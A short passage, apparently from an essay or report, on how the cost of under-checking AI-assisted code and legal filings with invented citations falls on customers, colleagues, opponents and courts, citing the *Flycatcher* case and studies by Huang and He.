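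In both settings, much of the loss falls on people who did not choose how carefully to check. Hidden faults in code affect customers and the colleagues who have to repair them. Opponents and judges spend the time that the filer saved on dealing with invented citations, and the defendant in *Flycatcher* lost the whole case. Huang and colleagues modelled this situation, in which checking less is rational for the worker but harms the institution. Large fines move some of the loss back to the lawyer, but only after someone else has done the checking. The developers in the study by He and colleagues had a target for the number of changes they completed, but the study mentions no target for the errors they let through.
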